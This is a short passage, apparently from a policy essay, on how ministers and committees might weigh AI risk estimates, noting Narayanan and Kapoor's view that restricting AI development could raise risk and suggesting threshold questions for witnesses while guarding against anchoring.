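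The table assumes that each measure reduces the risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase it. If they are right, restrictions do more harm when the risk is higher, because there is more risk for them to increase. Ministers who disagree about whether a measure would help should study its effects before arguing over the size of the risk.

A committee could therefore ask witnesses whether they think the risk is above 0.1, 2, 10 or 40 percent, which is easier than giving an exact figure. But such questions can anchor people, so the committee should first have the witnesses write down their own estimates.
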